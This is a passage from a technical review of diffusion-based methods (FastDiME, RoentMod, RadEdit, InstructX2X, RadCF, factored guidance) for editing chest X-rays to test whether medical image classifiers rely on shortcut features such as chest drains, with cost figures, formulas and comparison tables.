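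Astolfi and colleagues warn of another problem, which is that generated images have limited variety. In their study, the average CLIP similarity between images of the same concept was 0.74 for real images and between 0.86 and 0.91 for generated ones. Their generators worked from a fixed prompt without fine-tuning, so these figures may overstate the problem for DEPICT. Still, if a generator draws only typical pacemakers, a test set made with it can't show how a classifier responds to unusual ones.

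### Cost

Most of the work goes into training the generator and producing images. For the photographs, Jabbour and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion for 1.34 million steps with 64 images per step, or roughly 800 passes through a training set of 107,000. A hospital with a few thousand X-rays would have to use a generator trained elsewhere, which may not reproduce the features specific to that hospital.

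Astolfi and colleagues needed 5 to 10 minutes to generate 200 images on a graphics card with 10 GB of memory, or 1.5 to 3 seconds per image. At that speed, a test set of 1,000 images with 15 concepts and 25 shuffles per concept would require generating 376,000 images, which would take 6.5 to 13 days. The images don't depend on the target classifier, so an auditor can reuse them to test other classifiers on the same task.

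For yes-or-no concepts, the auditor can reduce computation by generating each image once from its original caption and once more for each concept, with that concept switched. Each shuffle then only selects which of the two versions to use. This would take 16,000 images and 7 to 13 hours, however many shuffles the auditor runs. But every result would depend on one random generation of each version, so it would be safer to generate a few of each.

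### Other ways to use a generator

Some related methods reduce the need for a list of concepts. *Explaining in Diffusion* (2024) uses a vision-language model to propose concepts, arranged from general to specific, and a text-to-image model to explain the classifier's decisions with them. Its applications range from face recognition to retinal images. *DEXTER* (2025) adjusts an image generator's prompt until the images produce the classifier output that the auditor is interested in, then describes in words what the images have in common. It needs no training data or labels, so it could suggest features that no caption mentions. But a feature that recurs in the images may come from the generator's own associations and have no effect on the classifier. Shuffling or editing that feature would be a sensible next step to check this.

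*Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) ranks concepts using existing images instead of generated ones. A vision-language model labels the images, which then serve as the concept examples for a sensitivity test like TCAV. The method can test very large numbers of concepts, but it needs access to the internals of the model being tested, and a shift in that model's internal representation may not correspond to any change that could occur in an image.

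Another limit of regeneration is that the new image shows a different room or patient, so a change in a single image's score can't be attributed to the shuffled concept. Better captions and generators would reduce this problem but not eliminate it. Only the average over the test set is informative. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property* (2026) instead starts from an existing image and changes one property in small steps, which shows how the classifier's prediction for that image responds.

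## Editing one feature in an existing image

Editing keeps the patient the same, unlike regeneration, so it can show how a feature affects the classifier's score for a single image. But editing models learn from X-rays in which drains and collapsed lungs appear together, so a model that removes the drain may also make the lung look healthier.

### Ordinary and shortcut counterfactuals

Most research on counterfactual images aims to explain a diagnosis. An ordinary counterfactual explanation is a realistic version of an image, changed as little as possible, that the target classifier puts in a different class. The editing program uses the classifier's output to guide its changes until the diagnosis flips, as in Han and colleagues' search for features that accompany a disease. Such an edit may fade the drain and close the gap around the lung at the same time, so a person has to judge which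 change affected the diagnosis.

A shortcut counterfactual changes the suspected shortcut and is meant to keep the true label the same. Weng and colleagues guide the edit with a separate classifier that recognises the suspected shortcut, such as a drain. They use the target classifier only after the edited image is finished.

Suppose a classifier scores an X-ray of a collapsed lung with a drain at 0.90. An ordinary counterfactual might change both the drain and the lung and score 0.45, which doesn't show how much each change contributed to the drop. If a shortcut counterfactual removes the drain and scores 0.60, the drain accounts for 0.30 of the original score, provided that nothing else changed.

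An auditor can use the same shortcut counterfactuals to test several products, as with regenerated images. But shortcut counterfactuals test only the feature the auditor named, while an ordinary counterfactual may reveal a feature that nobody suspected.

Small pixel changes can cause the shortcut classifier, like any network, to miss a drain that is still plainly visible. If the target classifier's score then stays the same, this would look like evidence that the target classifier doesn't use drains.

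### How FastDiME removes a drain

FastDiME, the method that Weng and colleagues developed, uses a diffusion model and a shortcut classifier. It first adds noise to the original image *x*₀:

*x*ₜ = √ᾱₜ · *x*₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε.

Here ε is random noise, and ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number *t* rises, so noise gradually replaces the image. For medical images, the team divided the process into 400 steps and added noise up to step 160. Adding noise up to a later step would allow larger changes but preserve less of the patient's original image.

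The program then works back from step 160 to a clean image. At each step, it does the following:

1. The diffusion model predicts the noise in the current image.
2. The program uses this prediction to estimate what the clean image looks like.
3. The shortcut classifier examines the estimate, and the program computes a gradient, which gives the direction in which to change each pixel to make a drain less likely.
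4. The program removes a little noise and shifts the image in that direction.
5. In the second half of the run, the program restores the original image outside a mask.

The gradient in step 3 also includes a penalty for moving away from the original. In full, it is

λ꜀∇*L*꜀ + λ₁∇*L*₁ + λₚ∇*L*ₚ,

where *L*꜀ is small when the shortcut classifier gives the desired answer, *L*₁ is the absolute pixel difference from the original, and *L*ₚ is the difference between features that a neural network extracts from the two images. The weights λ set the balance between the terms. If *L*₁ has too much weight, the drain stays; if it has too little, the patient changes. Weng and colleagues left out the third term for medical images. To add a drain, the program follows the same steps but guides the shortcut classifier towards the answer "drain".

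### Why a one-step estimate is faster

The shortcut classifier needs a reasonably clean image to give a useful gradient. FastDiME's predecessor, DiME, obtains one at every step by running the diffusion model through all the remaining steps. It uses the result for a single gradient, discards it, moves one step and starts again. With *T* steps, this takes about

*T* + (*T* − 1) + … + 1 = *T*(*T* + 1)/2

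runs of the diffusion model, so the cost grows with *T*². An edit that starts from step 160 would need 12,880 runs.

FastDiME rearranges the noising formula instead:

x̄ₜ = (*x*ₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε̄) / √ᾱₜ.

Here ε̄ is the noise predicted by the diffusion model and x̄ₜ is the estimated clean image. The program already computes ε̄ to remove the next bit of noise, so the estimate takes almost no extra computation. An edit from step 160 takes 160 runs of the model, and the number of runs grows with *T*.

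The estimate is poor at first because the formula multiplies errors in the predicted noise by √(1 − ᾱₜ)/√ᾱₜ. An error of 0.10 in the noise becomes an error of 0.17 in the image when ᾱₜ is 0.25, but only 0.03 when ᾱₜ is 0.90. The estimate also looks blurred early on because, in theory, the best estimate is the average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one.

Weng and colleagues argue that blur does little harm because shortcut features tend to be confined to a small area and less sensitive to it. This argument is more convincing for a pacemaker than for a thin drain. FastDiME's blurred image is an average of the possible clean images, so it gives a less noisy gradient than DiME's clean image, which is one random possibility. In a two-dimensional toy example, FastDiME moved towards the desired class more directly than DiME.

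The team measured speed by editing smiles in 1,000 photographs of faces, each 128 × 128 pixels, on a graphics card with 16 GB of memory:

| Method | Cost grows with | Total time | Memory (thousand MiB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | *T*² | 12 h 10 min | 1.6 |
| ACE (faster of two versions) | *N* × *T* | 2 h 18 min | 13.1 |
| GMD | *T* | 1 h 46 min | 4.2 |
| FastDiME without the mask | *T* | 36 min | 1.6 |
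| FastDiME | *T* | 46 min | 1.6 |
| FastDiME-2+ | *T* | 1 h 31 min | 1.6 |

ACE finds small adversarial changes in *N* updates and turns them into visible ones. FastDiME and GMD both use the one-step estimate. FastDiME applies the gradient for the estimate directly to the noisy image, while GMD traces the gradient back through the diffusion model, which takes more time and memory.

FastDiME was about 16 times as fast as DiME. The 20-fold speed-up the team advertises is for the version without the mask. The average of 2.8 seconds per face is also too low for the team's medical images, which had three times as many pixels.

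### A mask computed during the edit

The gradient can change pixels anywhere in the X-ray, so FastDiME compares the estimated clean image with the original and marks the places where they differ by more than a threshold. It widens these areas slightly to form a mask *M*ₜ, then combines the edited and original images:

new *x*ₜ = *M*ₜ · edited *x*ₜ + (1 − *M*ₜ) · original *x*ₜ.

The original has the same amount of noise as the edited image at that step, so the two parts fit together. The program creates the mask automatically and updates it at every step. It starts using the mask halfway through, because the early estimates are blurred and would differ from the original in too many places.

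ACE undoes unwanted changes in a separate inpainting step after the edit. No classifier guides this step, so it could bring the drain back. FastDiME applies its mask while the shortcut classifier is still guiding the edit, so the drain is less likely to return. Two slower versions, FastDiME-2 and FastDiME-2+, run the edit twice and use the mask from the first run throughout the second. Only FastDiME-2+ also applies a mask during the first run.

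The mask shows where the image has changed, which may not be where the drain is. If the gradient also alters the edge of the collapsed lung, the mask includes that edge and the alteration stays. The result therefore depends on whether the shortcut classifier can distinguish a drain from the disease that accompanies it.

To help with this, Weng and colleagues trained the shortcut classifier only on images of patients with a pneumothorax, so the presence of the disease can't help the classifier recognise a drain. The size of the lung collapse still could, if drains are more common with larger collapses. The diffusion model may cause a similar problem if it has learned that lungs without drains usually look healthy. The team calls such learned correlations an important limitation.

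Most failed edits have been attributed to the classifier that guides them. The classifier was trained on real images and may misclassify partly edited ones. Once its prediction flips, it stops guiding the edit, even if the feature is still visible.

### Image quality on medical data

The team compared the methods on three features in medical images. The pixel difference measures how close an edited image is to the original. FID compares the statistics of two sets of images, and a lower value means the sets look more alike. The last column is the average change in the classifier's confidence that the feature is present, and a larger change suggests a more complete edit.

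| Feature and data | Method | Pixel difference | FID | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker, CheXpert | DiME | 0.111 | 73.3 | 0.80 |
| | FastDiME | 0.090 | 61.4 | 0.76 |
| | FastDiME-2+ | 0.089 | 62.3 | 0.76 |
| Drain, NIH-CXR14 | DiME | 0.075 | 94.3 | 0.25 |
| | FastDiME | 0.055 | 64.1 | 0.22 |
| | FastDiME-2+ | 0.054 | 63.3 | 0.23 |
| Ruler markings, ISIC | DiME | 0.078 | 121.5 | 0.52 |
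| | FastDiME | 0.063 | 86.0 | 0.37 |
| | FastDiME-2+ | 0.062 | 87.0 | 0.39 |

FastDiME's images were closer to the originals and more realistic by these measures, but the edits were weaker. An unchanged image would have a pixel difference of 0 and a perfect FID, so part of the improvement may come from changing the images less. This matters most for the ruler markings, where the change in confidence fell from 0.52 to 0.37. Running the edit twice made little difference on any of the three datasets, although it took about twice as long on the faces.

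The average change in confidence was only 0.22 for drains, compared with 0.76 for pacemakers. Either many edits left a drain partly in place, or the classifier was unsure about drains to begin with. If the drains were still there, an auditor would underestimate the target classifier's reliance on them from its response to the edited images.

### Editing from a text prompt

FastDiME needs labelled examples of every suspected feature to train its shortcut classifiers. A diffusion model trained on X-rays and their written reports can instead follow a text prompt. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) builds such an editing tool from two existing models without further training.

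RoentMod edits chest X-rays by combining two models. RoentGen is a version of Stable Diffusion adapted to generate chest X-rays from text, and Stable Diffusion's image-to-image program starts from an existing picture instead of pure noise. RoentMod uses the image-to-image program's encoder to compress the X-ray into a smaller array of numbers, called its latent representation, and adds noise to that array. RoentGen's network then removes the noise, guided by a prompt such as "right upper lobe mass", and a decoder turns the result back into an X-ray.

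Two settings control the edit. Strength runs from 0 to 1 and determines how much noise the program adds. At 0, the X-ray stays the same, and at 1, very little of the original patient survives. Guidance determines how closely the result follows the prompt. At each step, the network predicts the noise once without the prompt (ε₀) and once with it (ε₁), and the program combines the two predictions:

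ε = ε₀ + *w*(ε₁ − ε₀).

When the guidance setting *w* is 0, the prompt has no effect. At 1, the program uses the prediction made with the prompt unchanged. Above 1, it exaggerates the difference between the predictions made with and without the prompt. High values add the requested finding more reliably but often make the image less realistic.

The article reports a guidance of 0.4 and a strength of 4, but the two numbers must have been swapped. Strength cannot exceed 1, and the 2025 preprint of *RoentMod* reports testing ten evenly spaced guidance values from 1.5 to 10 and ten strength values from 0.2 to 1. (The journal version misprints the lower limit for strength as 2.) The correct settings, strength 0.4 and guidance 4, seem to be rounded, since the nearest tested values are 0.38 and 4.33.

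Anyone repeating the study would need to correct the settings first. A guidance of 0.4 would move the prediction less than halfway towards the prompt, so the requested disease might not appear. A radiologist chose the settings after reviewing edits of only five X-rays, so images from another hospital may need different settings.

Cooke and colleagues suspect that classifiers for one disease rely on signs of another, so they use RoentMod to add diseases to normal X-rays. If a classifier's score for pneumonia rises after RoentMod adds a hernia, the hernia may be acting as a shortcut for pneumonia. RoentMod takes less than 2 seconds per image on a consumer graphics card and less than 30 seconds on an ordinary processor.

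This conclusion holds only if RoentMod adds nothing but the hernia, which the procedure does not guarantee. RoentMod adds noise to the entire X-ray, and the prompt affects every part of the image. An enlarged heart often appeared unrequested, including in 92% of the images to which the team added pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lung tissue). The two often occur together in real patients, so the image may be realistic but still unsuitable for testing oedema alone.

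### RadEdit's two masks

Masks can limit the effect of a prompt to part of the image. In *RadEdit*, Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) wanted to remove a pneumothorax (collapsed lung) but keep the chest drain. An existing method that used only a prompt could remove both, because the diffusion model had learned to associate them. Another method, DiffEdit, predicted a mask for the pneumothorax, but the mask often included the drain and missed parts of the collapse. With settings tuned on separate images, DiffEdit's masks had a Dice score of 18, where 0 means no overlap with the correct outline and 100 means a perfect match.

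Even when the mask is correct, editing strictly inside it may produce an area that doesn't match its surroundings, and a visible border may appear. RadEdit therefore uses an edit mask to mark what should change and a keep mask to mark what must stay the same. Everything outside both masks may adjust slightly to fit the edit.

RadEdit first adds noise to the original image and records the steps that lead back to it. It then repeats those steps with the following changes:

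1. Inside the edit mask, it follows the prompt with a guidance of 15. Elsewhere, it uses the prediction without a prompt, which amounts to a guidance of 0.
2. It removes a little noise from the whole image, reusing the recorded noise to preserve the original layout.
3. Inside the keep mask, it replaces the result with the original image at the same noise level.

The high guidance removes the disease thoroughly, and the prompt can be simple because it has no direct effect outside the edit mask. The prompt for removing a pneumothorax was "No acute cardiopulmonary process", radiologists' standard phrase for a normal X-ray. Where a drain crosses the collapsed area, the two masks overlap, and the keep mask takes priority because RadEdit applies it last.

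The method of recording the steps also affects the edited image. When RadEdit added oedema to healthy lungs, a segmentation network's lung outlines matched the original outlines with a Dice score of 93.9, close to the 95.5 for unedited images. With an older recording method, the score was 86.2.

Removing the pneumothorax and keeping the drain is the reverse of a shortcut counterfactual, because the true label changes while the suspected shortcut stays. A good classifier's pneumothorax score should fall, but a classifier that relies on the drain should still predict a pneumothorax. Pérez-García and colleagues created more than 600 such images from a collection whose test set had only 16 real examples of a drain without a pneumothorax. A classifier trained on that collection correctly classified 93% of the real test images and 18% of the edited ones.

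A classifier that gets these images wrong may be responding to another tube or to a remnant of the pneumothorax, rather than to the drain. As a check, the team tested a second classifier that had also learned to outline pneumothoraces and drains. It classified 82% of the edited images correctly, so most of them can't have contained an obvious remnant.

An auditor could also swap RadEdit's masks, using the drain as the edit mask and the collapsed lung as the keep mask, to produce a shortcut counterfactual. This would protect the lung better than FastDiME's automatic mask, except where the drain lies across the edge of the collapse. RadEdit assumes that correlated features are mostly in different places, and someone must outline the features in every image.

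### Finding the region from the instruction

*An Interpretable Local Editing Model for Counterfactual Medical Image Generation* (Min, You and colleagues, 2026) describes InstructX2X, an editing model that reduces the need for hand-drawn masks. The team trained it on pairs of X-rays taken of the same patient at different times, each with an instruction to add a finding, remove one or change its severity. They used only X-rays taken from back to front and aligned each pair by rotating, scaling and shifting one image.

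To edit a new X-ray, the program adds a fixed amount of noise and predicts that noise twice, once with the instruction and once without. The places where the two predictions differ most are those that the instruction affects. After scaling, the absolute difference forms a relevance map *R*. The program multiplies it by an anatomical mask *M*:

*G* = *M* × *R*.

The program edits only where the mask *G* is at least 0.1 and keeps the original image everywhere else. The mask combines boxes that radiologists drew around a given finding in other patients' X-rays, so it shows where the finding usually occurs. A user can replace it with a mask for the particular patient. The program also displays *G* as a red overlay, so an auditor can see which areas it was allowed to change.

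Anatomical masks exist for only eight findings, which probably exclude most devices suspected of being shortcuts. For anything else, the mask covers the whole image, so only the relevance map limits the edit. If the model has learned that drains and collapsed lungs appear together, the relevance map for "remove the drain" may include the edge of the lung.

Min and colleagues compared images edited with and without the restriction. The correlation between patients' recorded ages and the ages that a network estimated from the edited images was 0.82 without the restriction and 0.83 with it. A measure of how well the images preserved race was 0.96 without it and 0.98 with it. The model therefore seems to preserve age and race well even without the restriction, possibly because both images in each training pair show the same patient.

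The same training data may be less helpful for separating a disease from its treatment. A patient's race doesn't change between two X-rays, but a drain may disappear once a pneumothorax has healed. A model trained on such pairs could learn to remove both the drain and the pneumothorax when the instruction mentions only one.

RadEdit's correlation for age was only 0.48 in this comparison. But the team gave RadEdit the same typical-location masks that InstructX2X used, instead of masks drawn for each patient, so the result is weak evidence of how well RadEdit works when an auditor uses it as intended.

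A third approach restricts the diffusion model's attention, the mechanism through which one part of an image influences another. *Mask-Guided Attention Regulation for Anatomically Consistent Counterfactual CXR Synthesis* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) uses organ masks to suppress this influence outside the relevant anatomy and to strengthen the effect of disease words inside the target part of the lung. A segmentation network supplies the lung masks, so nobody has to draw them. Removing the restriction on anatomy lowered a measure of structural similarity from 0.80 to 0.76. Lung masks are less useful for editing a pacemaker, which usually lies under the skin of the upper chest.

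### Editing through a causal model

For attributes of the whole image, such as view, sex and age, a structural causal model offers another way to keep the patient the same. It is a set of variables in which a function determines each variable from its direct causes and an independent term for everything else:

*x*ₖ = *f*ₖ(paₖ, *u*ₖ).

Here paₖ stands for the direct causes of *x*ₖ, called its parents, and *u*ₖ contains all other influences. No variable may cause itself, even through a chain of other variables. For an X-ray, the parents might be the view, the patient's sex and age, and whether there is fluid around the lung. The term *u* then contains what is particular to this image, such as the shape of the patient's ribs.

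Editing takes three steps:

1. **Abduction:** infer *u* from the real image and its recorded attributes.
2. **Action:** set the chosen attribute to a new value.
3. **Prediction:** compute the image again from the new attributes and the same *u*.

For example, suppose a patient's heart appears 12 + *u* cm wide in a back-to-front X-ray and 14 + *u* cm wide in a front-to-back one, where *u* varies by patient. If a patient's heart measures 15.5 cm in a front-to-back X-ray, *u* is 1.5 cm. When the auditor changes the view to back-to-front, the predicted width is 12 + 1.5 = 13.5 cm. The patient's heart is still larger than average, but the edit has removed the 2 cm due to the view.

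Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, apply these steps to whole X-rays with a model called RadCF. An encoder *E* compresses the image, and a decoder *D* restores it. Between them is a flow, a network that moves the compressed image gradually towards random noise or back again. Both directions depend on the attributes:

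*u* = *T*⁻¹(*E*(*x*), pa),

*x*′ = *D*(*T*(*u*, pa′)).

The first line runs the flow from image to noise with the recorded attributes, and the second runs it back with the changed ones. If the attributes stay the same, the second run recovers the original image, apart from numerical errors and any detail the encoder discards. FastDiME and RoentMod add fresh random noise, so they don't guarantee this.

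### What to hold fixed, and what may be missing

Because a causal model also describes how attributes affect one another, it can produce the wrong edit for a shortcut test. In one version of Xing and colleagues' model, fluid around the lung influences the view, because patients with a lot of fluid are less mobile and so are more often X-rayed lying down. If the auditor removes the fluid and lets the model update the attributes that depend on it, the view may change too. The edited image might show how the patient's X-ray would have looked without the fluid, but a change in score could then come from either the fluid or the view.

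An auditor testing for shortcuts should therefore hold the other attributes at their recorded values, as Xing and colleagues do in their main experiments.

RadCF can hold only recorded attributes fixed. It assumes that no unrecorded factor influences both the attributes and the rest of the image. Severe illness could easily break this assumption, because it affects both the view and the number of tubes. If the data include the view but not the tubes, RadCF may remove some tubes when it changes the view, and an auditor would blame the view for the resulting change in score. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that real data probably violate the assumption and that nobody can test it directly from such data.

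RadCF was much better at changing attributes of the whole image than local ones. In the team's comparison with other causal methods, a separate classifier recognised the requested view in 99.6% of RadCF's edits and the requested sex in 96.4%, but the requested fluid status in only 65.9%. For medical devices in a Brazilian dataset, the rate was 72.9%. An auditor who used RadCF to remove devices might find little change in the target classifier's score simply because many devices were still visible.

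The team also replaced RadEdit's text input with recorded attributes so that it could change view, sex and age without a mask. This version succeeded in 60% of cases for view and 55% for sex, far below RadCF's rates. For fluid around the lung, it succeeded in 68% of cases, compared with 57% for the original RadEdit with a mask, but the original preserved the rest of the image better.

A causal model needs recorded values for all its attributes, but a hospital can adapt an existing model instead of training one from scratch. Xing and colleagues adapted a model trained on CheXpert to NIH-CXR14. They trained 24 million additional parameters in the flow, instead of the 766 million needed to train it from scratch, and adjusted the 84 million in the encoder and decoder. With 5% of the NIH images, the adapted model produced the requested view in 99.3% of edits, compared with 68.4% for a model trained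 from scratch on the same images.

### Choosing an editing method

The choice of editing method depends mainly on how much of the image the feature affects and what information the auditor already has, but also on what must stay fixed. An auditor who has outlines of both the drain and the collapsed lung should probably use RadEdit, even though Weng and colleagues designed FastDiME for small objects such as drains.

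| Feature to change | Method | Labels needed | Masks needed | Main assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small object, such as a pacemaker | FastDiME | Images with and without the object | None | The shortcut classifier and diffusion model can separate the object from the disease | Training both networks; about 3 seconds per small image |
| Object or disease near something that must stay | RadEdit | None for the edit; reports or disease labels to train the diffusion model | Edit and keep masks for each image | Correlated features are in different places | Drawing masks; the team trained its diffusion model on 487,680 images |
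| Diffuse disease, such as oedema | RoentMod | None for the edit | None | The prompt adds no other finding | No training; under 2 seconds per image on a graphics card |
| Disease that needs a specific location or severity | InstructX2X | Pairs of X-rays of the same patient, with instructions | Supplied for eight findings; optional for others | Other changes between the two X-rays don't affect the edit | Training on 19,204 pairs with eight high-end graphics cards |
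| Whole-image attribute, such as view, sex or age | RadCF | Recorded values of every attribute in the causal model | None | No unrecorded factor affects both the attributes and the image | Adapting about 108 million parameters to the hospital's data |

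## Checking that only the intended feature changed

An unintended change is a change to any feature other than the one the edit was meant to alter. For example, if an image-editing model has learned to associate drains with disease, it may remove both when an auditor asks it to remove only the drain. The auditor may then attribute a fall in the classifier's score to the missing drain when the missing signs of disease caused it.

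### How large the error can be

Suppose a classifier looks for fluid around the lung, which appears on an X-ray as a white area, or opacity. Doctors also use drains to remove this fluid, so drains and opacities often appear together, but this classifier ignores drains completely. An auditor removes the drain from 1,000 X-rays. In 300 of them, the editor also erases the opacity, which lowers the score by 0.6. The average score falls by

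0.30 × 0.6 = 0.18.

The test gives a drain effect of 0.18, although the true effect is zero. This false effect is larger than the 0.13 that Weng and colleagues measured for their biased classifier.

More generally, the measured effect is approximately

*e*ⱼ + Σₖ *p*ₖ · *e*ₖ.

Here *e*ⱼ is the effect of the intended change, *p*ₖ is the share of images in which feature *k* changed unintentionally, and *e*ₖ is the average effect of that change on the score. The formula is approximate because the effects of separate changes don't always add together. For instance, a score can't fall below 0, and a classifier may respond more strongly to an opacity when a drain is also present. If the editor leaves some proportion of the drains in place, the first term shrinks by the same proportion.

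Unintended changes can also hide a shortcut. Suppose removing the drain lowers another classifier's score by 0.12, but in 20% of the images the editor leaves a pale smudge that looks like fluid and raises the score by 0.6. The smudges raise the average score by 0.12, which cancels the drop, so the measured average effect is zero.

An auditor who knew how often removing the drain also erased the opacity (30%), and how much erasing the opacity changed the classifier's output (0.6), could subtract the false effect of 0.18. But measuring the 0.6 requires another edit that erases the opacity and keeps the drain, and that edit may make other unintended changes. Even if the 0.6 is correct, an auditor who estimates 20% instead of 30% would subtract only 0.12, leaving a false effect of 0.06.

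Looking at the individual score changes as well as the average can help the auditor find bad edits. In the first example, 700 scores stay the same and 300 fall by 0.6. A classifier that relied on drains would probably respond in more of the images, so the auditor has good reason to inspect those 300. The auditor could then discard the bad edits, but the drain may lie well away from the opacity in the images that remain, so the result might not apply to the discarded ones.

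### Composition, reversibility and effectiveness

An auditor can't compare the edited X-ray with a real one, because no one has an X-ray of the same patient at the same moment without the drain. Researchers instead measure properties that a correct edit should have. *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (Melistas, Spyrou and colleagues, 2024) describes three such properties, which earlier work derived from the mathematics of causal models.

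Let *E*(*x*, *a* → *b*) be the image the editor produces from *x* when the auditor changes an attribute from *a* to *b*, and let *d* be a distance between images. A common choice for *d* is LPIPS, which compares the features a neural network extracts from each image and is 0 for identical images.

| Property | How to compute it | Good result |
|---|---|---|
| Composition | *d*(*x*, *E*(*x*, *a* → *a*)): run the editor without changing any attribute (a null edit) | Close to 0 |
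| Reversibility | *d*(*x*, *E*(*E*(*x*, *a* → *b*), *b* → *a*)): make the edit, then undo it | Close to 0 |
| Effectiveness, target attribute | Share of edited images in which a concept classifier finds the requested value | Close to 1 |
| Effectiveness, other attributes | Share of edited images in which a concept classifier finds the original value | Close to 1 |

For a continuous attribute such as age, the average error replaces the share. Melistas and colleagues measure composition after one null edit and again after ten in a row. They leave out reversibility because some edits can't be undone. Removing a chest drain, for example, erases its path, so an editor that adds the drain back could reasonably put it somewhere else.

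Tests of composition and reversibility both miss the error in the example, where the editor always removes drains and opacities together. The composition test uses a null edit, which leaves the drain in place, so the editor would probably leave the opacity in place too. It could also pass the reversibility test by removing both features and then restoring both.

Xing and colleagues found that an editor can do well on null edits and still change other features when it makes a real edit. They compared several editors on 1,000 X-rays by changing whether there was fluid around the lung. SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion that they guided with text alone, had the best composition, meaning its null edits changed the images least (LPIPS of 0.015). But after it changed the fluid, a concept classifier detected the patient's original sex in only 68% of the images.

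Good reversibility may mean that the editor changed very little. In the main comparison of causal methods, the team used a hierarchical variational autoencoder (HVAE), an older type of generator, to change patients' ages. Its reversibility score was 0.000 (lower is better), but the apparent ages in the edited images were off from the requested ages by 22.5 years on average. RadCF had a worse reversibility score, 0.047, but was off by 9.4 years on average.

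Only the last row of the table directly measures unintended changes, and it depends on the quality of the concept classifiers.

### What else changes with the X-ray view

Changing the view is a demanding test because it alters the whole image. Xing and colleagues compared four methods on held-out images from NIH-CXR14:

| Method | Requested view found | Original sex found | Original fluid status found | Error in age, years | Composition | Reversibility |
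|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HVAE | 0.976 | 0.734 | 0.706 | 8.5 | 0.045 | 0.091 |
| Diffusion model | 0.957 | 0.953 | 0.759 | 7.3 | 0.032 | 0.067 |
| Flow on pixels | 0.984 | 0.931 | 0.762 | 7.6 | 0.011 | 0.048 |
| RadCF | 0.996 | 0.948 | 0.726 | 6.0 | 0.017 | 0.116 |

All four methods nearly always produced the requested view, but the HVAE also changed the apparent sex of about a quarter of the patients. RadCF changed apparent sex in about 5% of the images. If a target classifier's score depends on sex, an auditor who used the HVAE could mistake some of that dependence for an effect of the view.

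These figures include the concept classifiers' own mistakes. The sex classifier had an AUROC of 0.995 on real images, so most of the changes it detected after the HVAE's edits were probably real. The age classifier was wrong by an average of 5.1 years on real images, which accounts for most of RadCF's error of 6.0 years.

The fluid column is harder to interpret. The team used a separate concept classifier for each view, with AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.81 on real images, and after each edit they switched to the one for the new view. Some of the apparent changes in fluid must therefore be classifier errors, and some may come from the switch. When RadCF changed sex or age instead, the fluid status stayed the same in 81% and 83% of the images, compared with 73% for view. The difference suggests that changing the view altered some signs of fluid, but it doesn't show how many.

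The results for medical devices are a concern for anyone who audits for drains. In the Brazilian dataset, changing the view with RadCF preserved the apparent presence or absence of a device in only 67% of images. The concept classifier for devices had an AUROC of 0.94 on front-to-back images but 0.74 on back-to-front ones, which made up more than two thirds of the dataset. If a target classifier's score changed after these edits, an auditor couldn't tell whether it had responded to the view or to a device.

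### Attribute amplification

Some editors exaggerate features that should stay the same. *Mitigating attribute amplification in counterfactual image generation*, a 2024 paper by Tian Xia and others, named this problem after finding it in models fine-tuned using classifiers. The fine-tuning trains a generator to make images in which a classifier recognises the specified attributes. The generator can do this by making a female patient look more typically female, even when the edit is meant to change only the fluid around her lung.

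Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) show in *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* that guidance in diffusion models can have the same effect. Their model takes recorded attributes instead of a text prompt. At each step, it combines a noise prediction made without any attributes (ε₀) and one made with all of them (ε₁), using the same guidance formula as RoentMod. If an auditor changes the fluid status and sets the guidance to 3, the formula triples the influence of fluid, but also of the patient's sex and race, because ε₁ depends on all three.

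Factored guidance gives the attributes separate weights. The program predicts the noise once with only the attributes that should change (εₐ), with the others set to zero, and once with only the attributes that should stay the same (εₛ):

ε = ε₀ + *w*ₐ(εₐ − ε₀) + *w*ₛ(εₛ − ε₀).

With *w*ₐ at 3 and *w*ₛ at 1.2, the program strongly enforces the new fluid status and only slightly emphasises sex and race. It uses the same trained model but runs it three times per step instead of twice.

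The team tested this on 1,500 chest X-rays from the public MIMIC-CXR collection. The table gives the AUROC with which a concept classifier recognised each attribute in the edited images:

| Attribute changed | Guidance | Fluid | Sex | Race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid | 1 for all | 0.808 | 0.946 | 0.783 |
| Fluid | 3 for all | 0.986 | 0.999 | 0.938 |
| Fluid | 3 for fluid, 1.2 for the rest | 0.996 | 0.952 | 0.793 |
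| Sex | 1 for all | 0.888 | 0.924 | 0.756 |
| Sex | 3 for all | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.929 |
| Sex | 3 for sex, 1.2 for the rest | 0.894 | 1.000 | 0.745 |

On real images, the same concept classifier had an AUROC of 0.938 for fluid, 0.991 for sex and 0.864 for race. With a guidance of 3 for all attributes, race was easier to recognise in the edited images than in real ones, even though the edit targeted only fluid or sex. The usual measure of effectiveness would count this as excellent preservation, because the concept classifier predicts the original race more often. An auditor should look for suspiciously high values as well as low ones, or compare the concept classifier's scores before and after the edit.

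Suppose an auditor changes patients' sex with a guidance of 3 and the edit also exaggerates the disease. Patients with fluid then look sicker and patients without it look healthier. Even a target classifier that ignores sex will give them more extreme scores. The rises and falls may cancel in a signed average, but the average absolute change will be large. The target classifier's AUROC may also rise, which could hide a performance loss caused by a real shortcut.

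Factored guidance removed most of the amplification, but the result depends on its weights. With weights of 2.5 for sex and 1.0 for the rest, the AUROC for race was 0.043 lower than with ordinary guidance, because the strong signal for sex weakened the others. The team therefore used 1.2 for the rest, choosing the weights by trial and error. Ordinary guidance is also an imperfect reference, since it left race harder to recognise than in real images.

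Xia and colleagues found the same pattern in mammograms. The attributes were breast density and the circular markers that radiographers place on the skin. Such markers are a plausible shortcut feature. When they changed only the density, raising the guidance from 1 to 3 increased the AUROC for markers from 0.929 to 0.982, and in one example extra circles appeared on the breast. With factored guidance, the AUROC for markers was 0.916.

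The method may help least with drains. It assumes that, given the noisy image, the attributes that change are independent of those that stay the same. The team recommends grouping closely linked attributes, but if an auditor groups drains with disease, both get the same weight and the edit amplifies both. The attributes in the team's tests were only weakly correlated (between −0.15 and 0.12 for the reported chest X-ray pairs, and −0.04 for the mammograms), so the results don't show what happens when most patients with the disease have a drain.

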